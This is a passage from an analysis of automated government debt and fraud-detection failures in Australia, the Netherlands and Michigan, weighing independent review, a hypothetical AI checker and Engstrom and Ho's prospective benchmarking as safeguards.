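Independence from the agency was not enough to prevent the failures. Australia's tribunal was independent, but its first-stage decisions did not bind the department in other cases and usually stayed private. The Raad van State was also independent, and it had the authority the tribunal lacked. Its 2019 rulings could therefore end the all-or-nothing rule within months, but its earlier rulings had done much harm because most lower judges felt obliged to follow them.

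Replacing the human reviewers with an accurate AI would not have solved the problem in Australia, because the department could have disregarded the AI's decisions as it disregarded 424 decisions by people. An AI would have helped more if the government had let it examine every debt before the notice went out, without waiting for anyone to appeal. It could have checked whether the file contained evidence of what the person earned each fortnight, and stopped the notice if there was none. But the government would first have had to accept that it needed such evidence, and it was avoiding that.

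Engstrom and Ho propose a check they call prospective benchmarking, which does not depend on appeals. An agency would set aside a random sample of cases and have staff decide them without the algorithm, so that anyone could compare the results. If Michigan had held back 100 suspected fraud cases and staff had obtained weekly wages for each, they might have confirmed fraud in about seven. The agency would have known within weeks that its software was producing false accusations, instead of learning this from a review that began after the damage was done.

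Benchmarking the software against staff decisions can work only if the staff use a different method. If they had also used quarterly averages, they would have made the same false findings, and the comparison would have looked reassuring. Benchmarking would probably have missed the problem in the Netherlands too, because officials deciding by hand would have applied the same all-or-nothing rule as the computer, and the highest court would have agreed with both.
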